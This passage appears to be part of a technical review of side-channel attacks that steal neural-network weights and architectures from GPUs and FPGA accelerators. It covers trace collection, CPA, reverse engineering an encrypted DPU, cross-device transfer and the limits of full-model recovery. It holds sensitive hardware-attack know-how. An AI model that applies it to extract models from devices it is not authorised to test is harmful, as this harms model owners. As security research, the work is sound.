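The GPU's clock is unsteady, so the same partial sum appears at a slightly different time in each trace, and the researchers had to align the traces before comparing them. To find the leaks, they stretched and compressed whole traces until their patterns matched. This also weakened the signal, so for the attack itself they returned to the raw traces and aligned only the short segment around each leak.

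They then ran correlation power analysis (CPA) on the electromagnetic traces. The table gives their figures for EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, processing one image at a time.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Collecting the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Extracting each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
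| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Parameters reported as extracted | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

At these rates, extracting 9,564 parameters one after another would take about 40 days, and extracting 316 would take about 26 hours. Several computers can share the work because the weights of one kernel do not depend on those of another.

The time per weight barely depends on the number of candidates. For the 16-bit weights, the researchers considered only values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates. An 8-bit weight has only 256, but the attack was only a minute faster per weight on the Orin Nano. Most of the time is probably spent processing millions of traces rather than testing guesses.

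The researchers also tried the Orin Nano with 16 images at a time, and collecting and aligning the traces took five days. The GPU started 7,232 threads instead of 512, but it can run only a limited number at once, so the extra threads mostly made the computation longer. The number of traces needed to recover a weight rose from about 300,000 to 500,000.

### Repeating the attack on the second GPU

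Trace collection took ten days on the first GPU and one day on the Orin Nano. If it produced 20 million traces on the first and 3 million on the second, the researchers recorded traces only 1.5 times as fast on the Orin Nano, and most of the saving came from needing about a seventh as many. The shorter collection time therefore isn't evidence that experience with the first GPU made the second one easier. The number format changed along with the chip, because the older GPU doesn't support the 8-bit arithmetic used on the Orin Nano, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the chip or the format made the difference.

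Some of the work carried over. The researchers could again target partial sums, use the same leakage test and run the same correlation software, which they had written for a GPU and was typically ten times as fast as an existing CPU tool on millions of traces. But the code used different instructions, so they needed a new description of the partial sums. They also had to find a new place to measure, because the probe that had picked up a usable signal at the chip surface on the first board picked up none there on the second. They then had to search again for the right moments in the trace.

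The attacker only had to know the inputs for the 16-bit format, but had to choose them for the 8-bit format because up to four weights enter each partial sum together. The first convolutional layer was an exception because its input had only one channel, so each partial sum depended on one weight. For a fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, the researchers set three of every four inputs to zero, as described earlier. All 512 neurons receive the same inputs, so the attacker does not need a separate set of traces for each neuron.

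In deeper layers of the 8-bit network, the attacker can't set the inputs directly, and Horvath and colleagues did not recover any weights there. They suggest two ways to get the necessary zeros:

- The attacker can run the network on random inputs and keep only the traces in which the right three values happen to be zero. ReLU makes zeros common. If half of the values were zero, independently of each other, one trace in eight would qualify, and 300,000 usable traces would require 2.4 million recordings.
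- The attacker can calculate network inputs that produce zeros further in. For example, a neuron with weights 5 and 2 and no bias outputs 0 for the inputs 2 and −5. With ReLU, it also outputs 0 for 1 and −3, because the sum is negative. It is still unclear whether this works in practice for deeper layers, where many such conditions have to hold at once.

The attack also could not recover the biases of the 8-bit network. TensorRT stores them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which leaves about 4.3 billion candidates for each.

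Horvath and colleagues expect their method to work on other platforms, but write that each new attack would again begin with low-level reverse engineering. On a desktop or data-centre GPU, the attacker would also have to find out which of the many multiprocessors handle the target computation, and might need several probes at once. The results on the two Jetson boards are good evidence that the method transfers between GPU generations, but both boards come from one vendor and run the same software framework.

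The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia, which acknowledged them and recommended that users follow guidelines on preventing physical access and information leakage. A company that sells cameras or drones can hardly prevent its customers from physically accessing the devices they buy.

### Mapping an encrypted accelerator

An attacker can't read the design of the deep learning processing unit (DPU) in the same way. The DPU is a commercial AMD-Xilinx accelerator that customers load onto an FPGA. According to *Evil from Within* (2023), which shows how an attacker could hide a malicious circuit inside the DPU, its hardware code is on GitHub but encrypted under the IEEE 1735 industry standard. The vendor's design software can decrypt the code and build the circuit, but customers can't read the code.

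The DPU's circuit description is encrypted, but anyone with a suitable board can run networks of their own choice on the DPU and record its emissions. In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) used electromagnetic measurements to reconstruct its hidden organisation. According to a summary by Lomet and colleagues, this work revealed how the DPU divides up the input, how many channels and pixels it processes at once, and which parts of the hardware handle which channels.

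Suppose a chip processes four input channels at a time, and each group of four takes 100 clock cycles. A layer with one to four channels then takes 100 cycles, and a layer with five to eight takes 200. An attacker who runs layers of different sizes sees the time jump after every fourth channel and can infer that each group holds four channels. The attacker then changes the input on one channel at a time and notes when the signal changes. If channels 1 to 4 affect only the first 100 cycles, they belong to the same group. A real accelerator groups channels, pixels and outputs at the same time, so the attacker has to separate several overlapping patterns.

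The later stages of the attack build on this map. According to a review by Horváth and colleagues, Gongye and colleagues recovered details including the number and types of layers, the kernel sizes and the 8-bit weights. Gongye and colleagues found the kernel size by comparing traces with patterns from common configurations, then used it to recover the weights. An error in the kernel size would therefore give the wrong partial sums.

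The DPU is a harder target than most of the FPGA designs in earlier studies. In the comparison by Horvath and colleagues, it ran at 320 MHz, while the systolic arrays of Yoshida and colleagues ran at 25 MHz. A faster clock leaves less time between operations, which makes them harder to separate in a trace. The result is therefore strong evidence that neither encryption nor a high clock speed is enough to protect a commercial design.

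Once someone has published the organisation of a widely used accelerator, later attackers can start from it. The thesis *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* presents another attack on the DPU, SNATCH, which uses profiling to extract a network's architecture. But a map of the DPU would not describe another company's chip, such as Google's Edge TPU. Researchers recovered a model's layer details from that chip, according to NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*.

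Even for the DPU, a map may have to change with the configuration. *Evil from Within* gives the on-chip memory layout only for the configuration it examines, which has 16 banks for the data passing between layers, 17 for weights and one for biases.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) cites the attack by Gongye and colleagues to justify assuming that an attacker knows how an accelerator schedules its data and how much it computes in parallel. The DPU case shows that an attacker can obtain such knowledge from an encrypted design, but not how much work another design would take.

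### Automating the work for one family of designs

Lomet and colleagues automated part of this reverse engineering for accelerators generated by FINN, the design tool described in the previous section. FINN builds its accelerators from the same components and lets the user change certain settings, so an attacker can use it to generate every version the target might be. The attacker records traces of each version and trains a classifier on them. The classifier can then identify a new accelerator from its traces, so nobody has to study its circuit.

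Doubling the number of elements that work in parallel halves the time the accelerator takes to process each image, so the pattern in the trace repeats twice as often. Changing the number of bits in each value has a subtler effect, which was hardest to detect in the least parallel versions.

Each trace contained about 129,000 readings. The researchers reduced each trace to between 12 and 40 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of readings that vary most from trace to trace. Traces from the same version formed clusters.

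They then tried two simple classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the 13 stored traces most similar to the new one and picks their most common label. A random forest combines the predictions of 400 decision trees. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two settings, the degree of parallelism and the number format.

| Classifier | Traces averaged | Computing time | Average accuracy |
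|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 337 ms | 91.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 703 ms | 96.8% |
| Random forest | 1 | 421 ms | 96.7% |
| Random forest | 4 | 790 ms | 99.96% |

The paper's abstract reports that the random forest was more than 95% accurate with an attack phase of 337 ms. In the detailed results, however, 337 ms is the time for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which was only about 92% accurate on a single trace. The random forest took 421 ms. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since both times are under half a second.

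The average accuracy hides a difference between the two settings. With one trace, the random forest identified the degree of parallelism 99.7% of the time but the number format only about 93.7%. An attacker needs both, so a single trace gives a fully correct answer at most about 93.7% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier did worst on the least parallel 4-bit version, where it identified the number format 65.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two formats.

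These times cover only the computation for a new trace, not recording the trace, building the eight versions of the accelerator or collecting the 6,400 labelled traces. Training and tuning the classifiers took less than 20 seconds. When the researchers applied an older method of summarising traces to the same data, preparation took about 4.6 hours and each new trace took nearly two minutes. Their own method is much faster, but it speeds up a step that was already automatic.

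The classifier can't identify a version outside the attacker's collection. If the collection had only 4-bit and 6-bit examples, the classifier would label a 5-bit accelerator as one or the other, because it has no "neither" category. The attacker's sensor also has to share the accelerator's clock.

The number of versions can also grow quickly. Lomet and colleagues used the same settings for all five layers of their network, which gave eight versions. If each layer could have its own settings, there would be 8⁵ = 32,768 versions. The attacker would have to build them all and then, at 800 traces each, record about 26 million traces. Classifying each layer separately would need fewer examples, but the layers run at the same time, so their signals overlap.

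Lomet and colleagues tested one network on one FPGA board. For a different network, or for accelerators made with another design tool, the attacker would probably have to build a new collection and retrain the classifiers.

### Machine time and human effort

The table compares the three cases.

| | Jetson GPUs (Horvath and colleagues) | Encrypted DPU (Gongye and colleagues) | FINN accelerators (Lomet and colleagues) |
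|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown at the start | How TensorRT forms partial sums, and where and when they leak | How the circuit divides up and schedules the work | Degree of parallelism and number format |
| How the researchers found out | Assembly code, then leakage tests on a profiling device | Electromagnetic measurements | Comparison with traces of known versions |
| What they recovered | Weights from the first one or two layers, and some biases | Hardware organisation, then layer types, kernel sizes and weights | The two settings, but no weights |
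| Work for a new design | New code analysis and a new search for leaks | A new map of the circuit | A new collection of labelled traces |

Horvath et al. and Lomet et al. report computing time, but not how many people worked on the reverse engineering or for how long. For FINN, most of the unreported work is setting up the experiment. Once that is done, identifying another accelerator from the same collection takes almost no human effort.

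The missing figure matters much more for the Jetson boards, where people had to read the assembly code, work out the partial sums, find a place to measure and tune the alignment. They would have to repeat most of this for a new design. Collecting traces on the Orin Nano took a day, but only after this work was done, so that day is a poor guide to how long an attack on an unfamiliar GPU would take.

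## Does an attack carry over to another copy of the same chip?

An attack usually carries over to another copy of the same chip, though it sometimes takes much more effort. Two copies that run the same software compute the same values in the same order, so an attacker who has worked out the design does not have to do it again. The signal differs between copies, which matters little for some attacks, but a classifier trained on one copy may need twenty times as many traces on another.

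### How two copies differ

No two chips come out of a factory exactly alike. Their transistors vary slightly, so one copy draws a little more current per flipped bit than another, and within a chip some wires draw more than others. Other differences come from the chip's surroundings and the way the attacker measures it:

- **Board layout:** Capacitors and wiring smooth the current before it reaches the measuring point. On a board with different components, a sharp peak may become lower and wider.
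- **Probe position:** A probe picks up nearby circuits more strongly than distant ones, so moving it rescales some parts of the trace more than others. It can also turn a peak into a dip, because a magnetic field has a direction.
- **Temperature:** A warmer chip draws more current even when idle, which raises the whole trace. Its transistors also switch at a different speed.
- **Clock:** A slow clock stretches the trace. If a 100 MHz clock runs 0.1% slow, an operation in cycle 1,000 comes 10 nanoseconds late and one in cycle 10,000 comes 100 nanoseconds late. A late start of the recording, by contrast, shifts both by the same amount.
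- **Noise:** More noise leaves the average readings where they were, but the readings for different values overlap more.

The hypothetical chip in the first section drew 50 units of power plus 10 for each 1 bit. Suppose an attacker builds templates on that chip, and a second copy draws 20% more power throughout.

| Number of 1 bits | Reading on the first copy | Reading on the second copy | Closest template |
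|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 84 | 80, for three 1 bits |
| 3 | 80 | 96 | 100, for five 1 bits |
| 4 | 90 | 108 | 110, for six 1 bits |

The template attack gets all three values wrong, even though there is no noise and the second copy leaks just as clearly as the first. Correlation power analysis (CPA) would still work, because a change of scale leaves the correlation at 1.

A neural network trained on traces from one copy of a chip can learn to rely on exact signal levels and timings that hold only on that copy, because training strengthens whatever separates the examples. More traces from the same copy do not help, because they have the same peculiarities. The risk is greater if each class comes from a different board. If a researcher recorded all the 4-bit accelerators on one board and all the 6-bit ones on another, a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the board.

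### Evidence from encryption chips

The strongest evidence on differences between copies of a chip comes from chips that run encryption, not neural networks. In the studies below, the chip usually runs AES, a standard cipher, and the attacker recovers the secret key one byte at a time. The attack ranks all 256 candidates for each byte, ideally with the correct one at rank 0. Random guessing would give it an average rank of 127.5.

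In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) measured the power use of four boards with the same 8-bit microcontroller and used three keys. They trained classifiers on one combination of board and key and attacked another. Their best classifier was a neural network that received the whole trace, and the table shows how many traces it needed.

| Target | Traces needed |
|---|---|
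| Same board, same key | about 3 |
| Same board, new key | about 3 |
| New board, same key | 7 or more |
| New board, new key | just over 60 |

The last row is the realistic case, since an attacker does not know the target's key. Most earlier studies had tested only the case in the first row. For this network, changing only the key made no difference and changing only the board roughly doubled the work, but changing both multiplied it by about 20. A plausible reason is that with only one key in the training data, each input byte always corresponds to the same secret value. The network can then predict the secret value partly from the input's signal, but that correspondence no longer holds when the key changes.

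Bhasin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to overfitting, meaning that the attacker's network fits its training data too closely. During training, its accuracy kept rising on fresh traces from the training board but hardly improved on traces from another board. They had chosen an old 350-nanometre chip because such chips vary little from copy to copy, so they regarded their results as a best case for the attacker.

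In a larger study, *The more, the merrier?*, Grootjen (2024) trained a network on 50,000 traces from one 32-bit board and applied it unchanged to 14 others of the same type. The attack worked on all 14, although one of the two key bytes tested was slightly harder to recover on two of the boards. The boards were not identical, since one of two that were compared drew more power than the other. The gap was widest where the trace was highest, as one would expect from a difference in scale.

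*MIDSCAN*, a follow-up by Grootjen, Liu and Buhan on 14 boards, found that two convolutional networks needed only one trace per board. A simpler, fully connected network needed up to about 75 additional traces. The two boards that were hardest for it were among those whose traces differed most from the training board's.

Grootjen and colleagues suggest that attacks may transfer more easily between 32-bit chips than between 8-bit ones, since several other groups had trouble with 8-bit boards, including one that tested 30. But their traces were also very clean and all their boards used the same key, which made transfer easier. The experiment therefore matches the third row of the table above, where Bhasin and colleagues needed only about seven traces, rather than the fourth. It is good evidence that manufacturing differences between these boards are small, but weaker evidence that an attacker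 who faces an unknown key can ignore them.

### Moving the probe

Repositioning the probe on each new target also makes electromagnetic attacks harder to transfer. Bhasin and colleagues tested this by placing a probe three times at what was meant to be the same spot on a single board. Most networks trained on 40,000 traces from one placement could not recover the key byte within 20 traces from another.

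Ninan, Nimmo and colleagues collected 3 million traces from nine probe locations over several chips for *A Second Look at the Portability of Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks* (2024). According to Grootjen and colleagues, their network could attack a second 32-bit chip without adjustment if the probe was in the same location, but the traces differed more when the location changed.

One approach is to train on many probe positions at once. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues tested this in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026), using two laboratories, in Munich and Zurich, with separate equipment and separate copies of a 32-bit chip. Each lab recorded traces at 242 points, on an 11×11 grid at two heights. The Zurich team positioned its probe by eye, from a photo. One lab had at first unknowingly used a different variant of the chip, which behaved differently, so the labs had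 to take care to match their chips.

The researchers trained a network on the positions in one lab's data where they had found leakage, then tested it on the other lab's data. It detected leakage there too, though clearly less than on the chip it was trained on. They trained another network on the single best position, with about five times as many traces. This network was more accurate at that position on the original chip. On the other lab's chip, however, it found significant leakage at only one grid point, so variety in the training data mattered more for transfer than quantity.

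### Evidence from neural-network hardware

Far fewer researchers have tested attacks on neural networks across several copies of a chip. Timing attacks should carry over best, because the time a computation takes does not depend on how much current the chip draws. In *Time to Leak*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues demonstrated a cross-device attack that uses a network's execution time on an edge accelerator to learn about the model.

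Differences between copies of a chip have little effect on measurements of running time. If the clocks of two devices differ by 50 parts per million, a 10-millisecond computation takes only half a microsecond longer on one than on the other. The attacker can still tell apart two models whose running times differ by more than that. A single running time may help identify a model from a list of candidates, but it carries too little information to reveal millions of weights.

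The most detailed tests come from Meyers's doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026). Meyers attacked accelerators generated by FINN, the FPGA design tool described earlier, using voltage sensors on the same FPGA as the accelerator. One attack recovers the accelerator's folding, the number of neurons that take turns on one piece of hardware. Meyers trained a classifier on traces from one board and tested it on a second board of the same type.

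At room temperature, the classifier was 98% to 100% accurate on the second board, depending on the network. Meyers then put that board in a climate chamber at 0, 40 and 70 °C without retraining the classifier. Accuracy tended to fall as the temperature rose above the training temperature, but it never went below 93%. The classifier used ten summary features of each trace, such as how strongly it varied at certain frequencies, which are less sensitive to small shifts in time than the raw readings. Each trace was also an average of 100 runs, which removed much of the noise.

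The number of neurons in a layer was harder to recover. A classifier using ten features was 85% accurate on the training board but only 56% accurate on the second board. Accuracy on the second board rose to 79% with 30 features and was 76% with 50. An attacker would not know in advance that 30 was the best choice. When the attacker first determined the folding and then used a classifier trained for that folding, accuracy on the second board reached 100% with 30 features or more.

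The same experiments show that a difference between two copies of a chip can affect accuracy much less than a difference in design. A classifier trained only on layers without folding was 100% accurate on such layers, but on folded layers its accuracy fell to 48% on the training board and 44% on the second board.

Another attack in the thesis uses a neural network to reconstruct the accelerator's input images from voltage traces. The researchers measured success by counting how many of the reconstructed images of handwritten digits a classifier labelled correctly. The table shows results for attack networks trained on images at the accelerator's reduced precision.

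| FPGA board | Target | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| PYNQ-Z1 | Second board at 0 °C | 96.0% |
| PYNQ-Z1 | Second board at 25 °C | 96.4% |
| PYNQ-Z1 | Second board at 70 °C | 94.6% |
| ZCU104 | Same board as in training | 73.0% |
| ZCU104 | Second board | 55.1% |

On the smaller PYNQ-Z1, the attack worked almost as well on the second board as it could have, since the classifier labelled only 98.7% of the original images correctly. This was despite the researchers recompiling the accelerator for the second board, which changed the placement of its circuits on the chip. On the larger ZCU104, the classifier's accuracy on the reconstructed images was 18 percentage points lower for the second board than for the training board. The average error per pixel barely changed, from 31 to 30. But for attack networks trained on full-precision images, the structural similarity between originals and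 reconstructions, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.60 to 0.49.

Meyers concludes that the attacks remain effective across operating conditions and copies of the same hardware. The figures support this for the PYNQ-Z1. On the ZCU104, the attack lost about a quarter of its accuracy, though the remaining 55.1% is still far better than the 10% expected from guessing. The experiments used only two boards of each type, so they cannot show how much the result varies from one pair to another.

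### Normalising traces

The simplest remedy is to remove differences in level and scale before comparing traces. From each reading, the attacker subtracts the average of its set, then divides by the set's standard deviation. In the invented chip example, the first copy's readings of 70, 80 and 90 and the second copy's readings of 84, 96 and 108 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the templates fit again.

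Normalisation requires enough traces from the target to estimate the average and the standard deviation, and the target must process a similar mix of values. Suppose the second copy handled only values with three, four or five 1 bits. The readings would be 96, 108 and 120, which also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the attacker would read them as two, three and four. Normalising each point also doesn't correct for a stretched clock, so the attacker must align the traces as well. Bursztein and colleagues cite earlier work in which normalisation made template attacks across 16-bit microcontrollers considerably more effective.

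### Training on several units

If the training data come from several copies of a chip, a network can no longer rely on the quirks of one. Bhasin and colleagues trained on equal numbers of traces from two boards and attacked a third board that used a different key. In two of three tests, the attack worked about as well as on the training board. In the best case, it needed two traces instead of more than 20. In the third test, the improvement was smaller.

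The attacker needs several copies of the target and full control over each, and this may still not be enough. In *Ensuring Cross-Device Portability of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis* (2023), classifiers meant to recognise what a smartphone or development board was doing stayed below 20% accuracy even after training on a mixture of devices.

Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026), in *s-MDM*, tried to replace some of the physical copies with synthetic ones. Their generative network learns from two real boards and splits each trace into three parts:

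trace = signal for the secret value + random noise + style of the board

It then generates traces for imaginary boards by changing the style. In practice this rescales the noise and adds an offset at each point, while the signal for the secret value stays the same. The attacker trains the final classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic traces.

The researchers tested the attack on a fourth copy of their training board and on a Piñata, a training board with a related processor and a modified power supply. They recorded electromagnetic emissions from the copies but power from the Piñata, whose signal was far cleaner. The table gives the average rank of the correct key byte, where 0 is best. The Piñata results are from three training runs with different random starting points.

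| Training data | Fourth copy | Piñata |
|---|---|---|
| One board | 18.4 | 36.3, 18.0 and 17.0 |
| Two boards | 0, after 586 traces | 25.5, 1.0 and 235.5 |
| Three boards | 0, after 109 traces | 146.4, 239.1 and 243.8 |
| Two boards plus synthetic traces | 5.7 | 0.4, 0.7 and 3.3 |

For attacking the fourth copy, training on real boards worked better than training with synthetic variation. On the Piñata, however, training on three real boards gave results worse than guessing. The network consistently ranked the correct value near 240, close to the bottom, as if part of the signal had changed sign. Synthetic variation solved most of this problem. Training on real copies of one board, all measured in the same way, does not prepare a network for a different board and measuring method.

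The result comes from one unusual target. Sayadi and colleagues also cropped each board's traces around the point where that board leaked most, so an attacker would still have to find this point on the target board first.

### Adapting to the target

An attacker can also train a network on traces from one copy and then adjust it with traces from the target, which is called transfer learning or fine-tuning. In the study of smartphones and development boards, this raised accuracy to 98% for an iPhone 13 and 96% for the development board. Grootjen fine-tuned the network with 9,000 traces from each target board but gained nothing, because the original network already worked. When the target's traces were noisy, the fine-tuned network did worse than the original.

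Ordinary fine-tuning needs labelled traces, so the attacker must know the values the target processed. For a neural-network accelerator, this means running a network with known weights on the target. This is easy on a development board, but a locked commercial product may not let the attacker load another model.

Unsupervised domain adaptation does not need labels from the target device. It adjusts the attacker's classifier until its internal features have a similar distribution for traces from both devices. The attacker still has to record traces from the target to make this adjustment. This adds little work if the attacker has the device on a bench, but it rules out the attack if the attacker can record only a few runs.

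### Does CPA avoid the problem?

CPA should suffer less from differences between chips than a trained classifier does, because it compares predictions with the target's own traces, and correlation is unaffected by differences in level and scale. A constant delay doesn't matter either, because the attacker can compute the correlation at every point in the trace and look for the highest. Bursztein and colleagues go further and describe CPA as immune to problems with repositioning the probe, since there is no profiling chip to match.

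Differences between individual wires usually affect CPA only slightly. The Hamming-weight model assumes that every bit draws the same current. If one bit of eight draws twice as much as the others, the correlation for the correct guess, on random data without noise, falls from 1 to about 0.96.

An attack that uses correlation power analysis (CPA) may depend on a profiling device. BarraCUDA, for example, used one to find where and when the partial sums leak. If a new board has a different layout or clock, the attacker may have to find the leak again. If the clock is unsteady, as on the Jetson boards, the attacker also has to align the new traces.

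The data partly support the expectation. Bursztein and colleagues ran CPA on software AES and recovered full keys from both labs' chips, with neither lab using the other's data. However, the Zurich lab recorded more than four times as many traces per position for this test, so the results do not show whether one chip was harder to attack.

CPA also isn't necessarily the stronger attack just because it needs no profiling chip. On a chip with a dedicated AES circuit, CPA made little progress. The researchers then trained a network on one copy of the chip to predict how many bits would flip, and used its predictions in CPA in place of the raw traces. This hybrid worked much better. On a second copy, however, 128,000 traces per position did not reveal the full key, and the attack succeeded at only a few positions after roughly 660,000.

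None of these studies ran both CPA and a trained classifier on several copies of the same neural-network accelerator. The argument that CPA on weights transfers better between copies than a trained classifier therefore rests on how CPA works and on results from encryption chips.

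## Does recovering a few weights mean the whole model can be recovered?

An attacker who recovers a few weights cannot necessarily recover the whole model, even with full knowledge of the chip. Most published attacks stop after the first layer or two, which usually hold a tiny share of the weights. *Guess My Weight* recovered one weight out of 67, and *Kraken* recovered the 288 weights of a single layer. Deeper layers are harder to recover because of properties of the model rather than the chip.

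Correlation power analysis (CPA) also requires the inputs to each layer, which the attacker has to calculate from the weights recovered so far. A mistake in one layer can therefore cause the attack on the next layer to fail.

### Exact, functional and partial copies

A "recovered" model can mean any of three things:

- An exact copy has the same weights as the original, bit for bit.
- A functional copy behaves much like the original, although its weights may differ.
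- A partial copy contains only some of the original's layers.

A thief who wants a working model needs only a functional copy. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) distinguishes two goals for such a copy: accuracy on the task, and fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Two models that are each 84% accurate disagree on 32% of inputs if they never make a mistake on the same input.

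Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use a formal version of fidelity. An original f and a copy g are functionally equivalent if

Pr(|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two outputs must differ by at most 0.01 on at least 95% of inputs.

A functional copy of a network can have quite different weights from the original. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Coqueret and colleagues used this freedom in an attack on a microcontroller that recovers weights only up to a scaling factor. The attack uses electromagnetic traces only to tell whether a neuron is active, searches for inputs at which the neuron switches on or off, and calculates the weights from those inputs.

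A recovered copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters agreed with the original on 93.2% of test images, and a recovered copy of a small convolutional network agreed on 88.4%. These figures apply only if every reading of a neuron's state is correct. In measurements, a single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. A majority vote over 13 traces would, by calculation, raise this to more than 99.9%.

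### An attacker with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues, in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested how well CPA works with perfect measurements. They simulated noiseless traces that contain the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum. Their attacker knows the architecture, the order of the partial sums and when each one leaks, and does not have to recover the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers.

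The main target was a trained eight-layer network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy. Its weights are 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the attack recovers them one at a time, layer by layer. The researchers also attacked two larger image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and, for comparison, the AES cipher.

| Target | Layers attacked | Secret values | Noise-free traces | Result |
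|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 | Exact key |
| Eight-layer network | 8 | about 550,000 weights | about 5,000 | Functional copy |
| Eight-layer network | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 150,000 | Still no exact copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 | Functional copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | 200,000 | No complete copy |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have a similar number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. The results fit this, but three networks are weak evidence for it. Going from eight layers to 11 took four times as many traces. At that rate, a network with 21 layers would need about two million traces, ten times as many as the researchers tried. Their run with 200,000 traces used about 2,400 hours of GPU time,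 which they estimate cost more than $5,000.

AES is much easier to attack because it scrambles its data. If an attacker guesses one bit of the key wrongly, about half the bits of the result change, so the prediction for a wrong guess is nearly unrelated to the real signal. Two random bytes have the same number of 1 bits only about 20% of the time. Each noise-free trace therefore rules out about 80% of the remaining wrong candidates, and after five traces hardly any of the original 255 remain. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong sum, or sometimes exactly the right one.

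### How rounding hides a weight

A chip stores floating-point numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds its results to fit. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, and an attacker wants to tell the weight 1.23 from the next value up, 1.24. If the input is 0.3, the products are 0.369 and 0.372. The chip then adds the product to its running total.

| Running total before | Total after adding, weight 1.23 | Total after adding, weight 1.24 |
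|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| 5.00 | 5.37 | 5.37 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |

The two weights give different results if the total starts at zero, but the same result once it has reached 5.00. At that point, no measurement of the total can distinguish them. At 500, even a weight of zero would give the same total.

A different input may still separate the two weights. With an input of 0.7 and a running total of 5.00, the new totals are 5.86 and 5.87. The attacker therefore needs enough traces to include such inputs, and even then the two totals may contain the same number of 1 bits.

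Multiplication can also hide the difference between two weights. Multiplying 8.51 and 8.52 by 0.12 gives 1.02 in both cases after rounding to three significant digits. With weights of 1.51 and 1.52, the products are 0.181 and 0.182, so the attacker can tell the weights apart. Rounding hides the difference more easily when the weights have larger leading digits, because one step in the last digit is then a smaller fraction of the weight.

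The 16-bit format in the simulation is only a little more precise than this example, with 11 significant binary digits, or slightly more than three decimal ones. In the eight-layer network, the correct weight and a neighbour gave the same product for about 25% of inputs on average. After the addition, they gave the same total about half the time for the second weight in a kernel, and nearly always for weights late in a long sum. Running totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, and the longest sums in this network have 2,048 products.

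This explains why an exact copy takes so many traces. If two candidates give different totals for only one input in 10,000, the attacker needs about 10,000 traces to observe a single difference. The number of traces needed also depends on the leakage model. The Hamming distance depends on both the old and new totals, so it separates neighbouring weights more often than the Hamming weight does. The attack produced a functional copy from about 5,000 traces with the Hamming distance, compared with 20,000 with the Hamming weight.

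The first weight in each kernel is also hard to tell from its double, as in earlier attacks, because its running total starts at zero. In the four layers that Qaiss and colleagues list, the number of 1 bits in the products from the weight and its double differed by zero or one for at least 98% of inputs. A noise-free attack can use that small variation to find the right candidate, but noise on a chip can easily hide it.

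### Less variety in deeper layers

Correlation power analysis can distinguish candidate weights only if the inputs vary. An image classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to one of a few labels and discards most of the differences between images along the way. ReLU reduces the variation further because it outputs many zeros.

Suppose an input deep in the network is always either 0 or 2, and the running total starts at zero. With a weight of 5, the product is 0 or 10, which have zero and two 1 bits in binary. With a weight of 7, the product is 0 or 14, which have zero and three. Both predicted bit counts rise when the input changes from 0 to 2, so if one correlates perfectly with the signal, the other does too. More traces would not help unless they included a third input value.

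In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough to recover the second layer approximately. The third layer took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

Qaiss and colleagues found a partial remedy. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many positions in the image, and the inputs vary more at some positions than at others. At first, the simulated attacker used one fixed position for every weight, and the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces. When the attacker chose for each weight the position with the most distinct input values, the copy of VGG-11 matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

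This does not work in a fully connected layer, where each weight has only one input. In one such layer of VGG-11, the attack recovered few of the weights exactly, because many inputs were always zero. Weights on those inputs cannot be recovered from the sums, but they also do not affect the model's answers, so the copy was just as accurate without them.

### Ambiguous signs

A floating-point number stores its sign in a separate bit. If the inputs to a kernel are all positive, a weight of 1.5 gives the products 1.5, 3 and 4.5 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and a weight of −1.5 gives −1.5, −3 and −4.5. Each negative product has one more 1 bit than its positive counterpart. A constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so the two weights get the same score.

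The Hamming distance does not distinguish a kernel's weights from the same weights with every sign reversed, because the old and new running totals both change sign and the difference cancels out. Inputs of zero distinguish the two in principle, since their product has no sign to reverse. But even after the researchers added thousands of zeros, the predictions for the two signs still had a correlation above 0.998.

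How many layers have ambiguous signs depends on the architecture. The eight-layer network applies batch normalisation after ReLU, which makes some values negative again, so only its last layer has ambiguous signs. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 apply it before ReLU, so all the inputs to their deeper layers are zero or positive.

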